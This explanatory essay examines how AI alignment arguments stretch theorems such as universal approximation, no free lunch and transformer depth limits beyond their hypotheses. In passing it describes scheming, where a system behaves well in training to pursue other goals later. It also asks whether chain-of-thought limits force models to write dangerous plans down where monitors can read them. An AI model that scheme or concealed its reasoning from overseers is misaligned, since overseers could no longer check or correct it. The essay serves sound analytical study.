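# How alignment arguments borrow rigorous theorems and stretch their conclusions

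## What a theorem contributes to an argument about AI

A theorem is a proven mathematical statement that a certain conclusion follows whenever certain assumptions hold. People often cite theorems in arguments about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, some to show that disaster is likely and others to show that it is not. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a growing body of theoretical work on the alignment of language models, including a main line of research into hard limits on safety. The mathematics in such arguments is usually sound. Mistakes tend to enter in the step from the theorem's assumptions to the AI systems that companies build, and many arguments never state that step.

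### Networks, training and inductive bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or a question in coded form, and turns them into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the parameters, of which the largest networks have many billions. A program measures the network's error on data, or the reward that its behaviour earns, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates each adjustment from a small random batch of examples.

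Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs that were not used in its training. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, distinguish generalising to new test examples of the same kind from the broader sense of generalising to a different population or to the world outside the experiment. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a cow detector whose training and test photographs all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass, and so pass every test but miss a cow standing on sand.

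Data alone do not determine what a learner will do on new inputs. For example, the straight line y = x passes through the three data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the extra term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3, the line gives 3, the curve with c = 1 gives 9, and the curve with c = −1 gives −3. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favor one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

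*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows how to build in such a preference. Wilson fits a polynomial with many powers of x and adds a penalty of γ^j·w_j² for each coefficient w_j, with γ greater than 1, so higher powers are penalized more. The penalty rules out no curve, but it pushes the fit towards a straight line when the data lie on one and allows higher powers when they are needed to fit the data. Across three test problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did as well as or better than a plain 15th-order polynomial and a second-order one, whatever the amount of data. A neural network also has inductive biases, but they come from its architecture and training procedure together, and no one has a formula for them as simple as Wilson's penalty.

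### What alignment arguments try to establish

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy, the measurable stand-in that training improves. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose model A predicts human steering on wide roads slightly better than model B but handles rare hazards much worse. Because the hazards are so rare that they hardly affect the average score, model A can score better on the proxy and be far more dangerous on the road.

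The worry extends beyond cars. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, lists possible loss of control among the risks of general-purpose AI. An alignment argument tries to establish how a system, often one that does not exist yet, will behave in untested situations. A pessimist may conclude that training will produce scheming, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, while an optimist may conclude that training favours simple solutions and that scheming is not one of them. Both are claims about generalisation in the broad sense, and experiments on today's systems provide only indirect evidence about them. A theorem is appealing here largely because it covers every case that meets its conditions, tested or not.

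### The parts of a theorem

Pythagoras' theorem states that for every triangle in a flat plane, if one angle is a right angle, then a² + b² = c². The flat plane and the right angle are its hypotheses, the conditions it assumes. (Learning theorists also use "hypothesis" to mean a candidate solution.) Without the right-angle condition, the general statement is false. *The Role of Rigour*, a 2006 blog post on theoretical physics, recalls a Harvard mathematics course with true-or-false exams. A typical question stated a theorem, and if it got the assumptions even slightly wrong, the correct answer was "False".

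"For every" is a quantifier, which specifies how many cases a conclusion covers. Suppose the conclusion is "the network drives safely". If this is true for at least one setting of the parameters, training may never find that setting. If it is true for all settings, it is true for whichever one training finds. "For most settings" lies in between and needs a measure, a rule for assigning sizes to sets of possibilities. The choice of measure can change what is true of "most", just as most of Canada is wilderness by area but urban by population.

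The order of quantifiers also matters. "For every lock there exists a key that opens it" is true of an ordinary street, where each lock has its own key, but "There exists a key that opens every lock" would require a single key that opens them all.

### The argument around the theorem

An argument that uses a theorem to support a claim about the world needs four parts, even if some are left unstated. The table illustrates them with a simple physics argument that a car on a level motorway needs no fuel between cities.

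| Part | General form | The car |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | If the hypotheses hold, the formal conclusion holds. | If no friction or drag acts on a body moving along a straight, level track, it keeps its speed with no work from outside. |
| First bridge premise | The real system meets the hypotheses. | A car on a motorway is such a body. |
| Second bridge premise | The formal conclusion means the informal claim. | "No work" means "no fuel". |
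| Informal claim | The claim about the world. | The car needs no fuel. |

A bridge premise is an added claim that links a theorem to the world. Here the theorem is correct, but both bridge premises are false. The first is false because the tyres alone resist the motion of a 1,500-kilogram car with a force of roughly 100 to 200 newtons, and air drag adds to that. The second would be false even on a frictionless motorway, because an engine idling at a red light burns fuel while doing no work on the car's motion.

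Philosophers of science have a similar scheme. Bueno and French describe three steps in applying mathematics to physics. Scientists translate a physical situation into mathematics (immersion), derive a result (inference), and translate that result back into physical terms (interpretation). Soto and Bueno (2019) extend the scheme to physical laws in *A Framework for an Inferential Conception of Physical Laws*. A proof can justify the inference, but not the immersion or the interpretation.

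Arguments often leave out the bridge premises, and the mathematician Jacob Schwartz blamed the prestige of formulas. "An absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad," he wrote in an essay that Uneasy Money's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019) quotes at length. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, the economist Paul Romer (2015) calls one version of this problem "mathiness", a mixture of words and symbols that leaves room for slippage between the two. Lipton and Steinhardt found the same habit in machine learning, including theorems that lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claims. Their examples include one of Steinhardt's own papers.

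Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a careful example of the full form. They describe the intended behaviour as a large population of requirements, each with its own test cases and its own limit on acceptable loss (a score for error between 0 and 1). One of their theorems concerns a model that passes every check in a random sample of these requirements. By their formulas, if the sample contains 600 requirements with 35 fresh test cases each, a model that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 1% of all requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing every check.

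The explicit hypotheses are that the evaluators draw the requirements independently and fix the model beforehand, so anyone who changes the model in light of the results needs a fresh evaluation. The 5% is the chance that a bad model passes. The paper warns against reading it as the chance that a model that has passed is bad, which also depends on how common bad models are. The paper lists the second bridge premise, that satisfying this population of requirements amounts to doing what people want, among the unsolved problems.

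### Unsupported is not the same as false

If the car on the motorway is electric, friction still acts on it, so the first bridge premise is still false. The conclusion that the car burns no fuel is now true, but only because the car runs on electricity, which has nothing to do with the theorem.

When a theorem's hypothesis fails, the theorem no longer supports the conclusion, which then depends on other evidence. A well-known case in machine learning is Adam, an algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters during training. As Lipton and Steinhardt recount, the paper that introduced Adam included a theorem about convergence for convex problems, roughly those in which the error forms a single bowl. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem did not apply to Adam's most important use. Other researchers later showed that the proof was also wrong. The reason to use Adam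 is its strong performance in experiments.

A critic who shows that a theorem about catastrophe does not apply to real systems has not shown that those systems are safe, and the same caution applies to inferring danger from the failure of a safety theorem. Concluding that a claim is false because a hypothesis fails requires a second theorem, the converse. Pythagoras' theorem has a true converse, so if a triangle has no right angle, the equation a² + b² = c² fails too.

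If a theorem's conclusion turns out false, at least one of its hypotheses must be false. For example, a coasting car that slows down on a level road shows that some force acts on it. Karl Popper, in a passage that Uneasy Money quotes, held that the empirical sciences use logic almost exclusively in this way, to infer from a false conclusion that a premise is false.

### Theorems with imperfect assumptions

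Few real systems satisfy a theorem's hypotheses exactly, and a rule against every idealisation would exclude most of physics. Schwartz's example was the hydrogen atom. Its standard Schrödinger equation leaves out spin and relativistic effects, and physicists use it with the missing terms in mind. Treating a car as frictionless is likewise acceptable over short times, because we can work out how fast the error grows. At 90 kilometres an hour, tyre and air resistance together slow a typical coasting car by about 1% in the first second, and the car stops within five minutes.

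Cinera's forum post *A brief case for theorems* defends the use of theorems in AI safety. Cinera argues that a safety argument for a powerful system has to hold as the system becomes more capable, in situations far from its training, and for any systems it helps to build. The argument also has to justify very high confidence, because a failure might be irreversible. Theorems can meet these demands if their hypotheses describe real systems, which Cinera grants is a non-trivial condition. Cinera also grants that the case for theorems is strongest if capabilities jump suddenly, and weaker if progress is gradual enough for developers to test each generation and fix the problems they find.

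A commenter on the post gave an example of a useful theorem with a false hypothesis. Suppose someone proved that a program is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off, in a world that obeys Newton's physics. The real world is quantum-mechanical, but the proof could still be strong evidence, depending on the details. Cinera replied that a theorem of the form "X implies safety" is most useful when one's confidence in X is well above the confidence one already had in safety.

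If a theorem proves that X implies safety, S, then P(S) ≥ P(X). An engineer who gives a system a 60% chance of being safe, and who is 95% sure of X, should raise that estimate to at least 95% after seeing the proof. If the engineer is only 30% sure of X, the proof guarantees only a 30% chance of safety, which doesn't help because the estimate was already 60%. The argument also needs the second bridge premise, that formal safety means real safety. If that premise has a 90% chance of being true and X has a 95% chance, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.95 + 0.90 − 1, or 85%.

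When a theorem's hypotheses are idealised, the argument needs one more step. The probability that a road has exactly zero friction is zero, so the inequality guarantees nothing. X must instead be the weaker claim that the real system is close enough to the ideal for the conclusion to hold, and this claim needs its own theorem or experiments. The real disagreement about imperfect assumptions is over this claim. Defenders expect that researchers can start from modest hypotheses, test the results, and tighten them step by step, while sceptics expect that a detail outside the model will decide the outcome.

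Commenters on *A brief case for theorems* disagreed about how useful theorems have been. One called proofs in deep learning largely a failure, because useful ones are rarely tractable for such complex systems. Another doubted that theorem-proving had helped in any field of security, and someone replied that computer security and cryptography depend on it. The reply is right but applies only partly to AI, because cryptographers design a system to meet the hypotheses of a proof, whereas training produces a network's parameters without regard to any proof. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) observes that recent theory of deep learning often relies on stylised models that differ from frontier systems. It recommends treating theory as partial and using experiments to establish phenomena independently. This is a sensible way to find out whether a system is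 close enough to the idealised model.

### Questions for each theorem

For the theorems that people cite most often about AI, the bridge premises come down to a handful of questions, which a written audit can take one at a time:

- Universal approximation: some network can represent almost any function, but will training find the right one?
- No free lunch: all learning methods tie on average over all possible problems, but do real problems look like that average?
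- PAC-Bayes bounds: the proof caps the error on new inputs, but on which inputs, and is the cap low enough to exclude anything?
- Infinite-width limits: endlessly wide networks are easier to analyse, but do real ones behave like them?
- Convergence theorems: training reaches a certain point under ideal conditions; does it get there under real ones?
- Counting arguments: most solutions have some property, but most by what measure?
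- Optimal policies: the best possible agents tend to act in a certain way; do trained ones?
- Coherence theorems: consistent choices fit a "utility function", but is that the same as having a goal?
- Impossibility proofs: no method works in every case, but does safety require one that does?

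## Check whether universal approximation says what a network will learn

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. Roughly, it states that for almost any function there is a neural network that approximates it. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but its hypotheses don't involve data or training, so it cannot settle which network training will produce. Some people still cite it to argue that AI will match human abilities, and others to argue that no useful AI can be safe.

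### The theorem and its cost

The classic version concerns networks with one layer of units between input and output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed continuous curve σ that approaches 0 on the far left and 1 on the far right. The output is a weighted sum of m units:

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any tolerance ε above zero, the theorem guarantees that for some m there are weights that keep g(x) within ε of f(x) at every input in the set.

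The bounded set matters because a finite sum of such units flattens out far from zero, so it cannot follow a sine wave forever. Continuity is a milder restriction. Sutherland (2025) points out in *Universal Approximation* that a steep continuous ramp can approximate a sudden jump, with errors only in a very narrow strip. The assumption that m has no upper limit is more demanding. The order of the quantifiers also matters, because each function and each tolerance gets its own network.

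*A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains the proof in pictures. The output of a unit with a very large weight is almost a step, close to 0 on one side of some point and close to 1 on the other. Adding steps of different heights makes a staircase, and a fine enough staircase stays close to any continuous curve. Suppose the target is x² between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. The slope never exceeds 2, so stairs 0.05 wide keep the error within the tolerance, and 20 of them cover the interval. The largest error comes just before x = 1, where x² is almost 1 and the staircase is still at 0.95² = 0.9025.

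Building this staircase requires already knowing f, because the height of each stair comes from a value of f. The chapter compares the result to a lookup table. A learner has only the values of f at the training examples.

With more inputs, the stairs become cells in a grid. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and f never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. For a tolerance of 0.1, cells with sides of 0.1 are small enough, so each input needs 10 divisions. Two inputs need 10², or 100, cells. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Sutherland notes that approximating arbitrary continuous functions requires this exponential growth, so it is not a flaw in the proof. Yet ordinary networks with fewer than a million parameters can classify handwritten digits in images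 of this size. The functions people want must be far easier to approximate than continuous functions in general, and the theorem does not explain why.

Universal approximation is not unique to neural networks. Polynomials also have this property, by a much older theorem of Weierstrass, as do lookup tables and decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions). Sutherland gives the example of a function that predicts the next bit of a very smart human's reply to a text of up to 128,000 bytes. Some enormous neural network can approximate this function, as can some enormous decision tree.

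Universality makes learning harder to guarantee. A family of functions that can approximate anything can also fit any labels on any finite set of points. Sutherland shows that no method can therefore learn such a family with the standard guarantee for yes-or-no classification, which is that a fixed number of examples is enough whatever the problem. If networks learn well, the explanation has to include their inductive biases.

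### The claim that a large enough model can do anything humans can

In May 2025, the video channel Rational Animations released a video about the risk of human extinction from AI with ControlAI, a group that campaigns on that issue. As the universal approximation theorem appears on screen, the narrator claims that AI training draws on "fundamental principles of computation", and that these suggest a large enough model should manage any intellectual task humans can do.

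Viewers objected in comments on the published script. One wrote that polynomials and sine waves have the same property, and that the theorem is irrelevant to how well a learning algorithm generalises, which matters far more for general capabilities. This commenter first called the use of the theorem dishonest, but withdrew the word after someone suggested that the producers might just be confused. Another commenter added that the theorem does not even explain how networks represent real-world functions efficiently, because its construction is no more efficient than a lookup table. One of the producers later said the criticism seemed broadly correct and called the error an honest mistake, but reported that the script's main author disagreed.

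The first bridge premise is fairly safe, because answering written questions of limited length is close enough to a function on a bounded set. The second fails, because the existence of a network that approximates a function does not mean that a model a company trains will do the task. The network in the theorem might need 10⁷⁸⁴ units, and people might never find its weights.

A different theorem would have suited the video better. If a computer can work out a yes-or-no function of binary inputs in at most T steps, then some network of size on the order of T² computes the same function. So if a human skill amounts to an efficient computation, a network of feasible size can have that skill. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find that network.

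The video's claim may still be true, and by late 2026 there was much better evidence for it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day.

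This evidence comes from a model that has already been trained, so nobody has to infer that training will succeed from the fact that a suitable network exists. The evidence is limited because mathematics is only one field, its results are unusually easy to check, and a mathematician took part. The video also contained a better argument, which was that models improved steadily from GPT-2's short factual answers in 2019 to writing whole applications in 2025. That trend can stop, but it is at least based on trained models.

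### The claim that every useful network must fail

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, uses the same theorem to reach a pessimistic conclusion. This preprint argues that any universal approximator good enough for real tasks must fail catastrophically. A "catastrophe" here is a point where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output. The main proof has four steps:

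1. By a theorem of the mathematician Hassler Whitney, almost every smooth function has catastrophes densely throughout its inputs, meaning in every region, however small.
2. Real-world tasks are catastrophic too, because adversarial examples exist. These are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give a badly wrong answer.
3. Networks can approximate any continuous function, including the catastrophic ones.
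4. Therefore any useful network has dense catastrophic failures.

The conclusion replaces "can approximate unstable functions" with "is unstable". Universal approximation is a property of a family of networks, and a trained network is one member of that family, computing one function. The family also includes networks that approximate a constant function, but this doesn't imply that every network gives the same output for all inputs.

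Yao's claim about real-world tasks is meant to close this gap, since a network that does an unstable task well must be unstable too. But an adversarial example counts as an error only because the right answer has not changed. If invisible noise makes a network label a photograph of a cat as a truck, the correct label is still "cat", so the instability is in the network rather than the task. Adversarial examples are good evidence that trained networks are fragile, with or without the theorem.

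Another theorem in the preprint states that a large enough network chosen at random almost certainly has catastrophes nearly everywhere. Yao argues that the functions of large networks are dense in the space of smooth functions, meaning they can approximate any smooth function as closely as one likes, and that almost all smooth functions are catastrophic. But density alone does not determine probability, which depends on a measure. Fractions such as 3/8 are dense among the real numbers, yet a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction. Yao's proof sketch assumes that a measure on parameters turns into a suitable measure on functions as networks grow, but it does not specify either measure or prove the convergence. Even if the proof were repaired, the theorem would describe networks with random parameters, and training does not choose parameters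 at random.

The preprint also gets Whitney's theorem nearly backwards. A smooth map from one plane to another has a singular point wherever it squashes some direction flat. Whitney proved in 1955 that any such map has another arbitrarily close to it whose only singular points are folds, which lie along smooth curves, and cusps, which are isolated points. These singular points are sparse, and they need not be unstable. The function x², for example, has a singular point at 0, where its slope is zero, and moving the input from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by only 0.0001.

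The preprint's numbers reveal an error. For a network with two inputs and input changes of 0.001, Yao calculates that the maximum safe "complexity", measured, for instance, in parameters, is about 0.000028. A network with one parameter would be tens of thousands of times too complex, even if it ignored its input and always gave the same output. Yao then applies this limit to GPT-4, with an assumed 10¹² parameters, and finds it about 10¹⁷ times too complex. The formula describes what happens as complexity goes to infinity, so its value at a tiny fraction of one parameter is meaningless.

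The four-step proof uses only the facts that networks are universal approximators and that they are useful. Both are also true of polynomials, so by the same reasoning we would have to reject polynomial regression, which fits polynomials to data. But an engineer who fits braking distance with a quadratic in speed gets a gentle curve, even though other polynomials can take wild shapes. With a penalty like Wilson's, even a 15th-order polynomial can stay close to a straight line.

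When asking why networks work at all, Yao grants that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, because real data fill only a small part of the space of inputs, and that training favours locally stable solutions. That leaves the weaker claim that some inputs will always trigger dangerous behaviour. That claim may well be true, but the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### The minefield experiment

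Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, tested directly whether bad networks exist near the ones that training finds. The team, from Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, trained a network with SGD to separate two classes of points on a spiral. They recorded its parameters after every tenth pass through the data. From each of these points they then started a "poisoned" training run, which rewarded right answers on the training data and wrong answers on other data of the same kind:

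poisoned loss = (1 − β) × (loss for wrong answers on training data) + β × (loss for right answers on the other data)

The number β sets how much the second goal counts. The poisoned runs found bad networks close to every recorded point on SGD's path. All of them had near-perfect accuracy on the training data but scored below 53% on the test data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary SGD reached a network that fitted the training data perfectly and scored 98.5% on the test data. Huang and colleagues described SGD as dancing through a minefield. They got a similar result with photographs of house numbers. Using the same architecture and starting weights, both the ordinary and poisoned networks reached 100% training accuracy, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on the test data and the poisoned one scored 28.2%.

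The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses this experiment to reject the idea that networks generalise because they cannot represent functions that generalise badly. They can represent such functions, and some are close by, but ordinary training usually does not reach them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the larger volume of parameter space around good solutions. They also compared a neural network with a linear model of similar size but different inductive biases. Both fitted 50,000 small images perfectly, but the network scored 92% on new images and the linear model only 49%.

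The minefield experiment does not show that SGD always avoids networks that generalise badly. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) found that SGD ends at such a network if it trains first on random labels and then on the true ones. Common additions to plain SGD, such as momentum or randomly altered copies of the training images, undid the effect. The network that training finds therefore depends on the starting point and the training method. The test data in the minefield experiment were also of the same kind as the training data, so a score of 98.5% is no evidence about how a network will classify a cow on sand, or how an AI system will behave in a situation unlike its training.

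### What no transformer can do in one pass

Universal approximation guarantees only that some setting of a network's parameters comes close to the target function, and training may not find that setting. A proved limit applies to every setting, so it is a sounder basis for predictions about trained systems, provided that the systems meet the theorem's hypotheses.

The best-known limits of this kind concern transformers, the architecture of most large language models. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. When a model writes out intermediate steps (its chain of thought), later passes can use the results of earlier ones, so the model can spread a long calculation over many passes.

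According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of simple logic gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists sorting, multiplication and division among them. Working out the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects, applied one after another, is probably outside the class. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives another problem that is probably outside it, deciding whether a path connects two points in a web of links. Both exclusions depend on conjectures in complexity theory.

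Making the layers wider is unlikely to help. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth would probably need width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length to solve problems outside TC⁰. Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length is enough to solve the path problem.

These theorems are about inputs of ever-growing length. At any fixed length, a large enough circuit can be a lookup table, so only experiments can show where the limit begins to matter for real models. He and colleagues trained small transformers on the rearrangement problem, which has 60 possible answers, so guessing succeeds 1.7% of the time. Models that wrote out each step got every answer right for lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the written steps with irrelevant text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Without a chain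 of thought, models with two layers could follow about the first 8 rearrangements, models with four layers about 30, and models with eight layers about 110.

One of their results shows the difference between representing a solution and learning it. A fixed-depth circuit can solve a related rearrangement problem perfectly, but training did not produce that solution, and four-layer models without a chain of thought reached only 25% on lists of 128.

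*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) replaces the statements about growing inputs with numbers. It counts the elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that have to happen one after another between one readable token and the next. Adding 1,024 numbers counts as 10, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the count is at most 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the input length adds only 20 to the largest model's count.

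Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) used a slightly different definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Among open-weight models with a chain of thought, they found none with a depth above 17,000, and only slow growth in depth in recent years. Companies keep the designs of closed models secret, but they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

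The main hypotheses are that each pass has a fixed depth and that only readable tokens carry information back to the start of the next pass. Some newer designs violate them. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal numbers, rather than words, back into itself. If one pass has a depth of 10,000 and the model takes 1,000 latent steps, the depth between readable tokens becomes 10 million. The bridge premise therefore needs checking for each design, even when the system is a transformer.

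The theorems show that a model meeting their hypotheses must do some of its work through its text if it succeeds at a task that needs more consecutive steps than one pass can supply. Models can still do a lot without written reasoning. When irrelevant text replaced their reasoning, the open models that He and colleagues tested still solved 13% to 33% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and the largest model solved the most. The theorems also don't imply that the written steps describe the reasoning faithfully. The argument that a model could not form a dangerous plan without writing part of it down needs a further premise, that such a plan takes more consecutive steps than a single pass allows. None of these theorems establishes that premise, and several thousand consecutive operations might be enough to form such a plan.

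## Check what the no-free-lunch theorems average over

A network that can approximate anything needs an inductive bias to learn, and the no-free-lunch theorems extend this point to every learning method. Roughly, they state that all methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are the No Free Lunch theorems* reports that some people infer from this that fully general intelligence is impossible and that worries about advanced AI are therefore overblown. The inference fails because the average gives patternless problems the same weight as the problems people face.

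### Two theorems and a three-bit example

Wolpert (1996) proved the theorem for learning from labelled examples in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. In its simplest form, there are finitely many inputs, each with a fixed label. A learner sees some of the inputs with their labels and is scored by its error rate on the rest. All learners have the same average error rate when every possible labelling is given equal weight. With two labels, that rate is 1/2.

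*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a counterpart for search, in which an algorithm tries options one at a time to find a good one. Any advantage on one class of problems comes with an equal disadvantage on the rest. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, a searcher who never reopens a box needs 2.5 openings on average, whatever order they open the boxes in.

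Three bits are enough to show why the learning theorem holds. There are eight inputs, from 000 to 111. Suppose a learner has seen that 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0 and that 100 and 101 have the label 1. The obvious rule is to copy the first bit, which gives 0, 1 and 1 for the unseen inputs 011, 110 and 111. A contrarian learner fits the same five examples but guesses 1, 0 and 0. The data leave eight ways to label the unseen inputs:

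| True labels of 011, 110, 111 | Copier's errors | Contrarian's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

No other learner can do better or worse. Each unseen input has the label 1 in exactly four of the eight rows and 0 in the other four, so either guess is wrong in four rows.

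Now suppose the copier's row, 0, 1, 1, has probability 1/2, and the other seven rows have probability 1/14 each. The copier's expected error rate drops to about 29%, and the contrarian's rises to about 71%. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the general formula, an inner product, which here means multiplying a learner's error in each row by the row's probability and adding the results.

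Unequal weights do not always break the tie. If only the rows 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 are possible, and they are equally likely, every learner still averages 1/2. The tie breaks only if the data make 0 or 1 the more likely value for at least one unseen label.

### What equal weights assume

Giving every labelling equal weight amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain that if all labellings are equally likely, the next unseen label is still a coin toss after any number of examples. Nobody can learn in such a world, so all learners perform equally well. The same doubt about neutrality applies to arguments that give equal weight to every goal an AI might have.

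Wolpert's 1996 paper is about what one can prove without any assumptions about the problems. He grants that some algorithms do better in the real world, because real problems are not equally likely, but he says users must show that the true probabilities favour their chosen algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has just as much need to justify equal probabilities and has not done so. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole learning problems, as if they were drawn at random.

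A weaker no-free-lunch statement holds without any average. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly and another such learner does well. No single problem is hard for every learner. In the three-bit example, if the true labels are 1, 0 and 0, the copier gets everything wrong and the contrarian gets everything right.

Many standard methods also take as input a set of candidate rules that the user considers worth trying, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model. One such method picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. If the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, and there are enough of them for the number of candidates, the rule it picks does almost as well on new draws as the best candidate. A method that instead picks the candidate with the most training errors ends up with a rule close to the worst. The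 first method is therefore provably better, relative to the model. This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, because if labels are random, the best and worst candidates typically both err about half the time.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this defence suits deep learning less well, because it is hard to separate the method from the model. An engineer who chooses a set of candidate rules has stated an assumption that others can question, but nobody has written down a network's inductive biases in that way. Only experiments can show how well those biases fit real problems.

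### Evidence that real data are compressible

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments of this kind. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Because short programs are so few, at most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

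A model that predicts labels well can also compress them, because a label to which it gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct label in each of 10,000 yes-or-no examples, the labels take about 1,500 bits instead of 10,000, plus the bits that describe the model. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried. Random labels can almost never be compressed this way. They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem showing that if labels are random, with high probability no model whose description is much shorter than the data predicts them appreciably better than guessing.

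Real data are therefore very unlike the typical case in Wolpert's average. To find out whether networks favour the patterns in real data, the team converted tables about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained a small image-recognition network on them. Such a network is designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. That is false of these tables, but the network still generalised well.

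Language models showed a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-3, a 2020 model, gave to number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the short formula i × (i + 2). The probability fell exponentially with the length of a sequence's shortest formula. Untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters also favoured simple repeating sequences.

People sometimes cite the theorems to argue that an expert must choose a method by hand for each kind of problem. Goldblum and colleagues answer with a calculation. Suppose someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best. There is a more than 99% chance that its error rate on new examples of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in discussions of inductive bias. This conclusion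 goes slightly too far, since even the weaker statement shows that a learner needs some bias.

The data sets in these experiments may be simpler than problems nobody has tried, because researchers mostly collect data in which they expect to find a pattern. A preference for simple rules also doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended rule. For the cow detector trained on photographs of fields, "grass means cow" may be simpler than a rule that recognises cows.

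### The dispute over general intelligence

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems could quickly improve itself until it far surpassed them. He claimed, as one reason, that the no-free-lunch theorem proves general intelligence does not exist.

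Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply uses Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next flip is heads. After 1,000 heads in a row, this probability is 1,001/1,002, while a predictor that treats all sequences as equally likely still gives 1/2.

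Laplace's rule predicts other sequences less well as a result, but the difference is small. Measured in bits as above, 1,000 flips with exactly 500 heads take about 1,005 bits under Laplace's rule instead of 1,000, whereas 1,000 heads take only about 10. A person can also spot patterns that the rule misses, such as heads-tails-tails repeated. So in a world with patterns, some predictors are more general than others. Yudkowsky claimed that this argument against an intelligence explosion fails, not that he had proved one will happen. Chollet had other arguments, such as that human intelligence depends on culture, and they need separate answers.

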